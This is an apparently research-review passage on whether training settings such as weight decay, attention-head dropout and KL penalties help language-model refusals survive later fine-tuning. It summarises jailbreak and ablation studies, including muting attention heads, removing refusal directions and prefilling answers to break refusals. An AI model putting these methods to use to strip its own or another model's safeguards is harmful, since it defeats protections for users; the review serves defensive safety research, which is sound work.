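In all five cases, the best weight decay for later learning was above 0.1, and in four it was also above the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For the OLMo-2 model trained on more text, the pretraining loss was 2.6088 at a decay of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. A developer who chose by pretraining loss alone would have picked 0.1, but the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

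The drop in performance depends on how far the developer raises weight decay. Before any fine-tuning, this model scored 61% on five tests of language understanding at a decay of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter showed no drop on the same tests.

The time scale helps explain why the best decay was lower in the longer run. Both OLMo-2 runs had a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the short run took about 14,300 steps and the long run about 100,000. At the peak learning rate, the short run's best decay of 1.0 has a time scale of 2,500 steps, or 17% of the run. The long run's best decay of 0.3 has a time scale of about 8,300 steps, or 8% of the run. The best decay therefore fell by a factor of more than three, while the time scale as a share of the run fell only by about half. The long run was tested at only a few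 decay settings, so its true best value could be some way from 0.3.

Han and colleagues also checked whether other settings could explain the result. They pretrained nine more versions of OLMo-2 with three weight decay strengths and three learning rates. Separately, they fine-tuned 216 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of fine-tuning decay. Higher pretraining decay still gave better results.

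They propose three explanations:

- **More linearly separable representations.** They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal activity. The probes were generally more accurate on models pretrained with stronger decay, so fine-tuning may have had better-organized information to work with.
- **Lower-rank attention.** Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on others. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that decide which tokens to draw on, but hardly changed the ones that decide what information to pass along. A lower rank means that fewer independent patterns make up the matrix.
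- **Less overfitting.** The gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text shrank steadily as decay rose.

The evidence for these explanations is correlational. Stronger decay changed all of these properties and improved later learning, but no experiment changed one property while holding the others fixed.

### The safety experiment

Han and colleagues also tested how well the models learned from safety examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, so safety examples made up between 1.5% and 9% of the data. Each run used three epochs and a batch size of 64, which took about 1,000 steps. They then gave the models 100 harmful prompts, and a separate scoring model rated each answer from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

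They report that stronger pretraining decay improved learning here, as it did on the reasoning tasks, but they present the safety scores only as plots. The test set was small and each decay setting had only one pretrained model, so differences between settings could be partly due to chance.

The models answered the harmful prompts straight after safety training, so the experiment measured how well they learned safe behaviour, not whether it lasted. A model that learns to refuse from 300 examples could keep refusing through later fine-tuning, or unlearn refusal just as quickly.

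### Whether a more plastic model loses safety more easily

Strong weight decay in pretraining can make a model more plastic, meaning quicker to learn, and such a model might lose more of its safety training when a customer fine-tunes it on data without refusals. Some evidence supports this. Han and colleagues compared each model's general language ability before and after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, and the more plastic models sometimes lost more of it, though they still tended to finish with higher general ability than the less plastic models. Bordt and colleagues saw faster forgetting under strong decay, but this is weaker support because the decay in their experiment was acting during the forgetting itself. Here, the strong decay ends with pretraining, before the safety training begins.

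Learning more does not have to mean forgetting more, however. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an approximation that separates two causes of forgetting:

rise in the old loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

The curvature is how sharply the old loss bends upwards in the direction the weights move. Doubling the distance they move quadruples the forgetting, and halving the curvature halves it. L2-SP limits the distance, while pretraining choices can change the curvature.

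Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding weights where small changes do little harm. They then fine-tuned this model and a conventionally pretrained one on computer code. When the two performed equally well on the code, loss on general text had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the other. Guo and colleagues found that using a variant of SAM during benign fine-tuning reduced the early loss of refusals, though the protection weakened with more fine-tuning. SAM is a different method from weight decay, and neither study shows whether weight decay would increase or decrease the curvature around refusals.

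The organization of a network's internal features may also matter. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) found that small image-generating networks with well-organized features forgot much less when the new training was compatible with those features. Earlier work had found that such networks were also more adaptable. Han and colleagues saw more separable representations under strong weight decay, which could bring a similar benefit, but linear probes measure a much narrower kind of organization. It is also unclear whether a customer's data would be compatible with refusing.

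A plastic model might also need less fine-tuning. If it reaches the customer's target in half as many steps, its weights may move less, and it may keep more of its safety training than a slower learner would. Comparing models after a fixed number of steps would miss this, so they need to be compared when they reach the same target.

Even if a plastic model loses more safety, it may still end up safer. In a hypothetical example, a model pretrained with a decay of 0.1 has an ASR of 10% after safety training and 30% after benign fine-tuning, while one pretrained with a decay of 1.0 goes from 4% to 28%. The second model's ASR rises more (24 percentage points, compared with 20), but it is lower at both stages. Researchers should therefore report the final ASR as well as the increase.

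### What a direct test would require

None of the closest studies measured how weight decay affects safety after further training. Han and colleagues varied weight decay and measured safety, but did not train the models further. Kotha and Liang varied it in fine-tuning but measured only loss. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) tested how the learning rate, batch size and number of examples in fine-tuning affect harmfulness, but did not test weight decay.

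A proper test of pretraining decay would take a lot of compute. Each of Han and colleagues' shorter OLMo-2 pretraining runs took two days on a machine with eight H100 chips. Detecting a five-point difference in ASR takes seven runs per setting, as worked out earlier, so comparing decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 would take 42 days on one such machine before any safety training began. The longer runs took two weeks each, so the same comparison would take 42 weeks.

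The learning rate complicates experiments on weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that stronger decay raised the best learning rate when a model trained repeatedly on the same data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a higher pretraining learning rate reduced later forgetting in models with 6 million parameters. An experimenter who retuned the learning rate for each decay strength could therefore mistake the effect of the learning rate for the effect of decay. Keeping the learning rate fixed avoids this but may put some decay strengths at a disadvantage, so the experiment should include both versions.

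Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining would be an unreliable guide to choosing weight decay. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss under strong decay fell much more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished below the loss under weak decay, so an early comparison would have favoured the wrong setting.

It is also uncertain whether the plasticity benefit holds in much larger models or in those that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues, who trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, list both as open questions in a summary of their work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026).

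A first step that takes less compute would be to fine-tune the safety-trained models from their experiment on one of the six reasoning datasets until they reach equal accuracy, then give them the harmful prompts again. This would need no new pretraining. With one pretrained model per setting, it could detect only a large effect, but it would show whether the full experiment is worth running.

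## Adding dropout during safety training

A developer can also regularize the safety training itself, for example with dropout, which should make refusal depend less on any small group of the model's parts. Models trained with whole attention heads switched off at random resist attempts to bypass their refusals far better than the original models. No published study appears to have tested whether those refusals also last longer in later training. LoRA fine-tuning often includes a milder form of dropout, whose effect on safety seems to be unmeasured.

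### How dropout could spread refusal

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work in parallel and pick out information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

Suppose that refusal depends on one attention head, and that training switches off each head with a probability of 0.5. In the half of steps where that head is off, the model fails to refuse, and the gradient strengthens any other heads that can help produce the refusal. Once five heads can each trigger a refusal alone, all five are off in only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of steps, so a sixth would add little. At a dropout rate of 0.05, the original head would be off in only 5% of steps, so training would do much less to strengthen a backup.

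The software divides the outputs of the remaining heads by 1 minus the dropout rate, which keeps the average total the same. At a rate of 0.5, this doubles the outputs. After training, all the heads stay on.

### Evidence that refusal depends on few heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled attention heads one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without each head. Disabling the head with the largest divergence for each harmful request raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4% to 64%. One head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. Most heads made almost no difference when disabled alone.

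The size of the effect depends on how the experimenter disables a head. Zhou and colleagues got their largest effects by flattening a head's attention, so that it drew equally on all earlier tokens instead of picking out the important ones. They also tried muting heads, which means shrinking their output to almost nothing. Muting is closer to what dropout does, and it had much less effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

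| How they chose the heads | Average rise in ASR from flattening (percentage points) | Average rise in ASR from muting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Once for a whole set of requests | 63 to 68 | 0 to 2 |
| Separately for each request | 46 to 50 | 22 to 30 |

The ranges cover two sets of harmful requests, and the averages cover groups of one to five heads. The model could therefore often function without the output of a few important heads, so dropout would have less to fix.

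Muting more heads does break refusal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly their output pointed along the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In their examples from four chat models, muting the top 20 to 50 heads turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Both this study and the one by Zhou and colleagues found that a small share of heads matters most, but they identified different heads. Most of the heads Huang and colleagues muted were in the middle and upper layers, whereas the most important head Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-Chat was near the bottom.

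Some of this structure may predate safety training. When Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights back into the safety-trained model, the model stayed nearly as safe. Safety training may therefore partly teach the rest of the network to use attention heads that pretraining shaped.

### Attention-head dropout

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Huang and colleagues started with four models that already refused harmful requests and trained them further:

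1. They collected each model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless ones from Alpaca.
2. They fine-tuned the model on both sets for ten epochs, giving the harmful instructions 20% of the weight in the training objective and the harmless ones 80%.
3. For the harmful instructions, they switched off each head in every layer with a probability of 0.5. For the harmless ones, they left all the heads on.

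They then attacked the models with four automated methods for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The ASR columns below summarize the four attacks, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Model | Average ASR before | Average ASR after | Highest ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 46.4% | 45.6% |
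| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 95% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 94% | 8.4% | 21.0% | 69.9% | 70.0% |

General ability fell only slightly. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on a set of science questions. Over-refusal rose by 2 points in that model and fell slightly in the other three. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the small losses came from the dropout or from the narrow set of harmless examples. They warn that dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 can cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability, but give no figures.

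After the training, harmfulness rose much more slowly as the researchers muted more heads, which they would expect if refusal had spread out. However, they compared each model only with its original version, not with a copy that had the same extra training without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from additional training in refusing.

Extra refusal training can have a large effect by itself, but not in every model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a comparison method that trains models to recover and refuse after a harmful opening, without switching anything off. It cut Gemma2-2B's average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 40.9% to 2.6%, but Gemma2-9B's only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

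### Building backup refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong take a more targeted approach than random dropout. They call a model "fail-open" if losing one internal mechanism is enough to stop it refusing, and "fail-closed" if other mechanisms still produce the refusal. Their method builds backups in rounds:

1. Find a refusal direction whose removal stops the model refusing.
2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, from the model's internal activity on harmful prompts.
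3. Train the model to refuse without them. On harmless prompts, leave the activity alone and use a KL penalty to keep the answers close to the original model's.

If h is the model's internal activity and r is a refusal direction of length 1, removing the refusal direction replaces h with h − (h · r)r. This removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

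Coalson and Hong ran up to ten rounds on five models and kept the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on a separate set of prompts. The average ASR under six jailbreak methods fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Average accuracy on general ability tests fell from 63.4% to 62.9%. Over-refusal was a bigger problem in some models. Gemma2-9B answered all of the safe but suspicious-looking XSTest prompts before the training and 76% of them afterwards.

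They also ran a control that removed only the newest direction in each round. In both versions, Llama-3-8B learned several directions that could each trigger refusals when added to harmless prompts. Removing all ten directions then raised the attack success rate to 97% in the control but only 1% in the full version, so the control's directions did not work as independent backups. Random dropout could have the same weakness if it often leaves enough of the old mechanism active for the model to keep relying on it.

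DeepRefusal, one of the defences in the comparison, is closer to dropout because it removes a single refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. Its average attack success rate was 3.3%, twice that of the fail-closed method. DeepRefusal also trains models to refuse after a harmful opening, so how they choose what to remove is not the only difference between the two methods.

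The backups did not protect against every kind of attack. The fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests when an attacker could set the opening words of the answer. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

### Resisting attacks and surviving later training

These experiments tested robustness to attacks that change the prompt or interfere with the model's internal activity while its weights stay fixed. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong fine-tuned their finished models on a new task, so neither study measured persistence.

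Coalson and Hong use the word "persistence" for their finding that many refusal directions from earlier rounds of safety training remained active in the final model. The later rounds were also safety training, so the result gives little evidence of whether those directions would survive benign fine-tuning by a customer.

Redundant refusal mechanisms could help refusals survive fine-tuning, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a model has five such mechanisms and a round of fine-tuning has a 30% chance of disabling each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five depend on the same final step and fine-tuning has a 30% chance of disabling that step, the chance is at least 30%. Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning disturbs the last steps before refusal, which suggests that shared failures are a real possibility.

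Other safety training that works on a model's internal activity has failed to last. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes of this activity to guide safety training. Later LoRA fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the added safety, even when all the conversations were benign. The method did not use attention-head dropout, so refusals trained with dropout might survive fine-tuning better, but resistance to jailbreaks is not enough evidence to assume they will.

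### Ordinary dropout in LoRA fine-tuning

Ordinary dropout switches off individual numbers instead of whole heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, each head outputs 128 numbers. At a dropout rate of 0.1, about 13 would be missing at any step, and the other 115 could still carry most of the signal. Training would therefore do little to build a backup for the head.

LoRA dropout is milder still, because it usually applies only to the input of the small trained correction. If W is a frozen weight matrix, B and A are the two thin matrices, x is the input and s is a fixed scale, the layer computes

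output = Wx + s × BA × dropout(x).

With LoRA dropout, the frozen weights always receive the full input. If they already contain the refusal mechanism, dropout never switches it off during training and so doesn't directly push the model to spread that mechanism out.

LoRA dropout might still affect persistence by limiting the correction. In the simplest case, a linear layer trained on squared error, dropout at rate p has the same average effect as adding this penalty to the loss:

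p / (1 − p) × the sum of (weight × input)²

Here the penalty applies to the correction's weights, so it pulls the model back towards its starting point, as weight decay does in LoRA. The factor p / (1 − p) is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.05, 0.11 at 0.1 and 1 at 0.5, so the pull is fairly weak at the usual rates. This is only a rough guide, because real language models are not linear.

Studies of safety use different dropout rates but do not compare them:

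| Study | Dropout | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5, on whole heads | Attacks on fixed models |
| Coalson and Hong | 0.05, in their LoRA runs | Attacks on fixed models |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | 0, in LoRA | Later fine-tuning, benign and harmful |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 0.05, in LoRA | Later fine-tuning with some harmful examples |
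| Alssum and colleagues | 0.1, in LoRA | Later fine-tuning, benign and partly harmful |

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dropout rate of 0.1 does not reliably protect refusals. Llama-2-7B was given safety training and then fine-tuned on one of three harmless datasets, with the same dropout rate each time. The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the dataset. It was 6.2% after training on film-review sentiment, 46.4% after Python code and 66.0% after school maths. Without a run at zero dropout, we can't tell whether dropout reduced the damage, increased it or had no effect.

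Entesari and Fazlyab's *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares defences against harmful fine-tuning, also doesn't test the effect of dropout. They used a dropout rate of 0.05 for every defence, which makes the comparison fairer, and their own hyperparameter search varied three other settings. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B on an equal mix of film reviews and harmful examples raised the share of test prompts that drew answers flagged as harmful from 35% to about 55%.

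A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that varied ordinary dropout and measured safety, whether right after safety training or after further fine-tuning. Researchers have varied other settings. For example, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) examines training duration and learning rate, and compares LoRA with full fine-tuning.

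Any test of dropout would need a matched comparison, because models tend to fit their training data more slowly with dropout. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment usually grew as the loss on the harmful training data fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference.

This test would need far less computing than testing weight decay in pretraining. Comparing LoRA dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 with seven seeds each would take 21 short fine-tuning runs. For attention-head dropout, an experimenter could repeat Huang and colleagues' safety training seven times with dropout and seven times without, then give all 14 models the same benign fine-tuning. Comparing the two groups' ASR before and after the benign fine-tuning would show how much robustness dropout adds and whether that advantage lasts.

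## Setting the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model during reinforcement learning. How well it protects refusals depends on the penalty's weight, β, relative to the reward for complying, the prompts used in training, and how the reference model behaves. Several developers have dropped the penalty when training models on maths and code. Refusals mostly seem to survive this kind of training, but the evidence does not show how much the penalty would have helped.

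### The objective and its best solution

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The average covers the training prompts and the answers that the new model writes to them. Lambert derives the model that maximizes this objective. For each answer to a prompt:

best probability = reference model's probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

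Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers to that prompt, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. That divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so no other model can score higher on the objective.

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. The odds of compliance start at 0.01 / 0.99, and the best solution multiplies them by exp(1/β):

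| β | Odds multiplied by | Compliance in the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty fails because its maximum is smaller than the reward gained by always complying. A model that always complied would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, from the reference model. The penalty would subtract 0.46 points, while the extra compliance would add 0.99. Keeping compliance below 5% would require a β of at least 0.61.

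Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The same β can therefore be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another.

The formula gives the end point of training but not how quickly a model reaches it. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With five answers per prompt and a 1% compliance rate, about 95% of groups would contain only refusals, and the reward from those groups would not push the model toward either compliance or refusal. A short run could therefore end long before compliance reached the level in the table.

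### Training prompts and the reference model's faults

The KL penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. If those prompts are all maths problems, nothing in the objective directly discourages the model from changing how it answers harmful requests. The penalty may still limit such changes indirectly, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

To protect safety behaviour directly, a developer could add harmful requests to the training prompts and give every answer to them the same reward. The KL penalty then makes the reference model's own behaviour optimal on those prompts.

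The KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference model complies with 30% of some type of harmful request and the reward favours neither compliance nor refusal, the optimal policy also complies with 30%. If the reward favours refusal by 1 point, compliance falls to 14% at a penalty coefficient (β) of 1, 5.5% at 0.5 and almost zero at 0.1. A strong penalty therefore slows the correction of bad behaviour as well as the loss of good behaviour.

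*Safety Instincts* (2025) shows this trade-off in reinforcement learning for safety. With β at 0.0001, the trained model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 on HumanEval, a coding test. With β at 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. A β of 0.005 gave the best general ability and still resisted 98.3% of attacks.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the related point that once a model is close to the best solution of a penalized objective, making its bad outputs even rarer must reduce the penalized reward. The experiments used a high penalty coefficient of 10 to make this effect visible. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

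Changing the reference model partway through training weakens the protection. In the first example, one round at β = 0.5 raises compliance from 1% to 7%. If the developer then makes the new model the reference and trains to the best solution again, compliance reaches 36%, and a third round raises it to 80%. Each round's change looks modest when measured from that round's starting point. A developer who runs several rounds can avoid this by keeping the original safety-trained model as the reference, though this may limit what the model learns.

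### Estimating the divergence

Developers commonly use one of two formulas to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. If r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the new model's:

K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

The table applies both to the example in the first section, where the reference model refused 98% of the time and the new model 80%, treating each answer as a single token:

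| Sampled answer | How often the new model gives it | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80% | 1.225 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Complies | 20% | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both average to the true divergence, and K3 varies less from sample to sample. However, an estimator with the right average can still push the weights in the wrong direction, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, demonstrate. The result depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the training loss, which it differentiates directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with all four combinations:

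| Estimator | Where the software puts it | Average effect on the weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, token by token | Stable |

When the K1 estimator is in the loss, the KL penalty doesn't work even if a developer sets β to 0.1, because its gradient averages to zero and adds only noise. A reported β is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the estimator and whether it is in the reward or the loss.

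GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. In the example with 1% compliance, the best solution under a penalty on the swapped divergence would have 51%, 80% and 90% compliance at β = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 7%, 60% and 99.6% under the usual penalty. With the swapped version, refusals decline sooner as β is lowered but never disappear, because the penalty grows without limit as refusals approach zero. These figures are only a rough guide, since real answers contain many tokens.

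Shah and colleagues found that using the K1 estimator of KL divergence in the reward produced better models than using the K3 estimator in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored a relative 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The researchers did not test refusals.

*Abstention as an Action* (2026) identifies another weakness of the usual penalty in models that learn when to decline to answer. The penalty's pull towards the reference model fades as a model gets close to always declining. The same mathematics applies to a model that gets close to always complying. If the reference model complies 1% of the time, the pull on the log-odds is 100 times weaker at 99.9% compliance than at 50%. The reward's push weakens even more, by a factor of about 250, so correcting a faulty reward late in training may restore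 refusals only slowly. Swapping the two models in the divergence would keep the pull strong.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

One argument for a KL penalty is that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using both SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than those trained with SFT.

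The close fit mentioned in the first section, an R² of 0.96, comes from a toy experiment. In these language models, the R² was 0.71. For the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognize pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tested how well the KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits, predicted how much it forgot about clothing.

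Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well in the toy experiment, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. Methods such as L2-SP, which limit how far the weights move, may therefore control forgetting less directly than a limit on the model's outputs would.

None of the reinforcement learning runs had an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller drift to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes itself during training. Such answers are already fairly likely under the model, so learning from them requires smaller changes than imitating someone else's. In the toy experiment, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning did when its labels were chosen to minimize the KL divergence.

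*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across all its models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14 points on other tasks after SFT on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, with a KL divergence of 3.0. After GRPO on an arithmetic game, it lost only 0.9 points, with a divergence of 34.9. KL divergence may therefore be of little use for comparing forgetting between models trained on different tasks.

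Chen and colleagues tested the penalty by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at 0. Both settings gave about the same balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than the penalty, explains most of reinforcement learning's advantage. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch.

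Neither study shows what happens to refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and truthfulness, but not harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged them with three tests of other abilities. After GRPO on general knowledge questions, Qwen 2.5 7B lost an average of 0.2 points across the five tests. The average would have been the same if the model had lost five points on each safety dataset and gained three on each of the other tests.

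The theory is also unsettled. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning without a penalty finds the fully successful model closest to the starting one. If the starting model used two correct methods 70% and 30% of the time, the trained model would keep those proportions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a different simplified model and concludes that training without a penalty leaves only the correct methods that were most likely at the start, so the 30% method would disappear. If the same thing happened to styles of answer, a careful but less common style could vanish even though the reward did not count against it.

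*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities, and found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the answers did. On-policy data may therefore not be the main factor in every kind of training.

### Early stopping, weight averaging and stronger penalties

Researchers questioned the value of the penalty well before developers began to drop it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. As the language models moved away from their starting point, their scores from the large reward model rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not improve those scores at a given KL divergence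 from the starting point, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) compared ways to stop reinforcement learning from human feedback from eroding a model's earlier abilities. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave a better balance between reward and retained abilities than a larger KL penalty. The abilities tested included reading comprehension and translation, but not refusals. Averaging with a model from before safety training could weaken refusals, since it moves the weights back towards that model.

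Later work has found more limits to the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) examined training that improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. It restarted training from the best checkpoint, used that checkpoint as the reference model, and tried several penalty strengths. With these penalties, the model stagnated instead of improving further, so stopping at the best checkpoint might have worked about as well. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), only a strong penalty (β = 1.0) helped prevent catastrophic updates, and it reduced performance.

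The penalty can also stabilize asynchronous training, which early stopping cannot do. In asynchronous training, the copy of the model that writes the answers lags behind the copy that learns from them, which saves time but can make training unstable. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously on an arithmetic game. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β at only 0.005, provided they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. This stability may allow longer runs, but it does not imply that refusals last longer too.

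These studies use different estimators, rewards and reference models, so they do not give a single best value of β. They do suggest comparing any model trained with a penalty to an earlier checkpoint from an unpenalized run with equal task performance. If the two are equally safe, early stopping would have been enough.

### Why developers drop the penalty

According to Lambert, most training from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026. Developers have mainly dropped it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. A model has less room to exploit such a check than a reward model's mistakes, so one of the main reasons for the penalty is weaker there.

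*DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, gives a different reason for removing the KL penalty. A model moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so *DAPO* removes the penalty as unnecessary. This explains why the penalty may interfere with reasoning, but not why refusals would survive without it.

The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family trained without the penalty. The developers justify this by saying that omitting the penalty is common practice, allows less restricted updates, and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. Their training was asynchronous, like the runs that Shah and colleagues could stabilize only with a penalty. However, it included other safeguards, such as a correction for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains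 the model.

The Olmo 3 developers also found that training on a mix of tasks limited over-optimization. When they trained a model only to follow precise instructions, its chat answers got worse as its instruction scores rose. Adding maths, code and general chat prevented this, partly because another model graded the chat answers. A varied set of tasks can therefore partly replace the KL penalty, at least for behaviour that the rewards cover.

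Olmo 3's training kept another common restraint, clipping, which discourages large changes in a token's probability relative to the recent copy of the model that wrote the answers. Clipping limits the size of each update but not the total drift from the original model. If a token started at a probability of 1% and each update raised it by a fifth, it would reach 95% after 25 updates.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for maths. A developer could vary the penalty to keep it strong on harmful requests and weak on maths, although DeepSeek does not describe using it this way to restrict harmful requests.

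DeepSeek also corrected the K3 estimator. An older copy of the model writes the answers, so some of their tokens may have become very unlikely under the current model. The original estimator can give these tokens very large weights. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the current model gives it 0.1%, the weight is 500. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older copy. This makes the gradient correct on average and, according to the developers, helps training converge stably.

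### Refusals after training without a penalty

*Olmo 3* reports safety scores after each stage of training, where higher is safer. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

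Three of the four models became slightly safer during reinforcement learning, and one lost 2.3 points. The developers later extended the Think 32B run from 750 steps to 2,300. Its safety score rose to 83.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Longer training without a KL penalty therefore does not necessarily erode safety, even when other behaviour gets worse.

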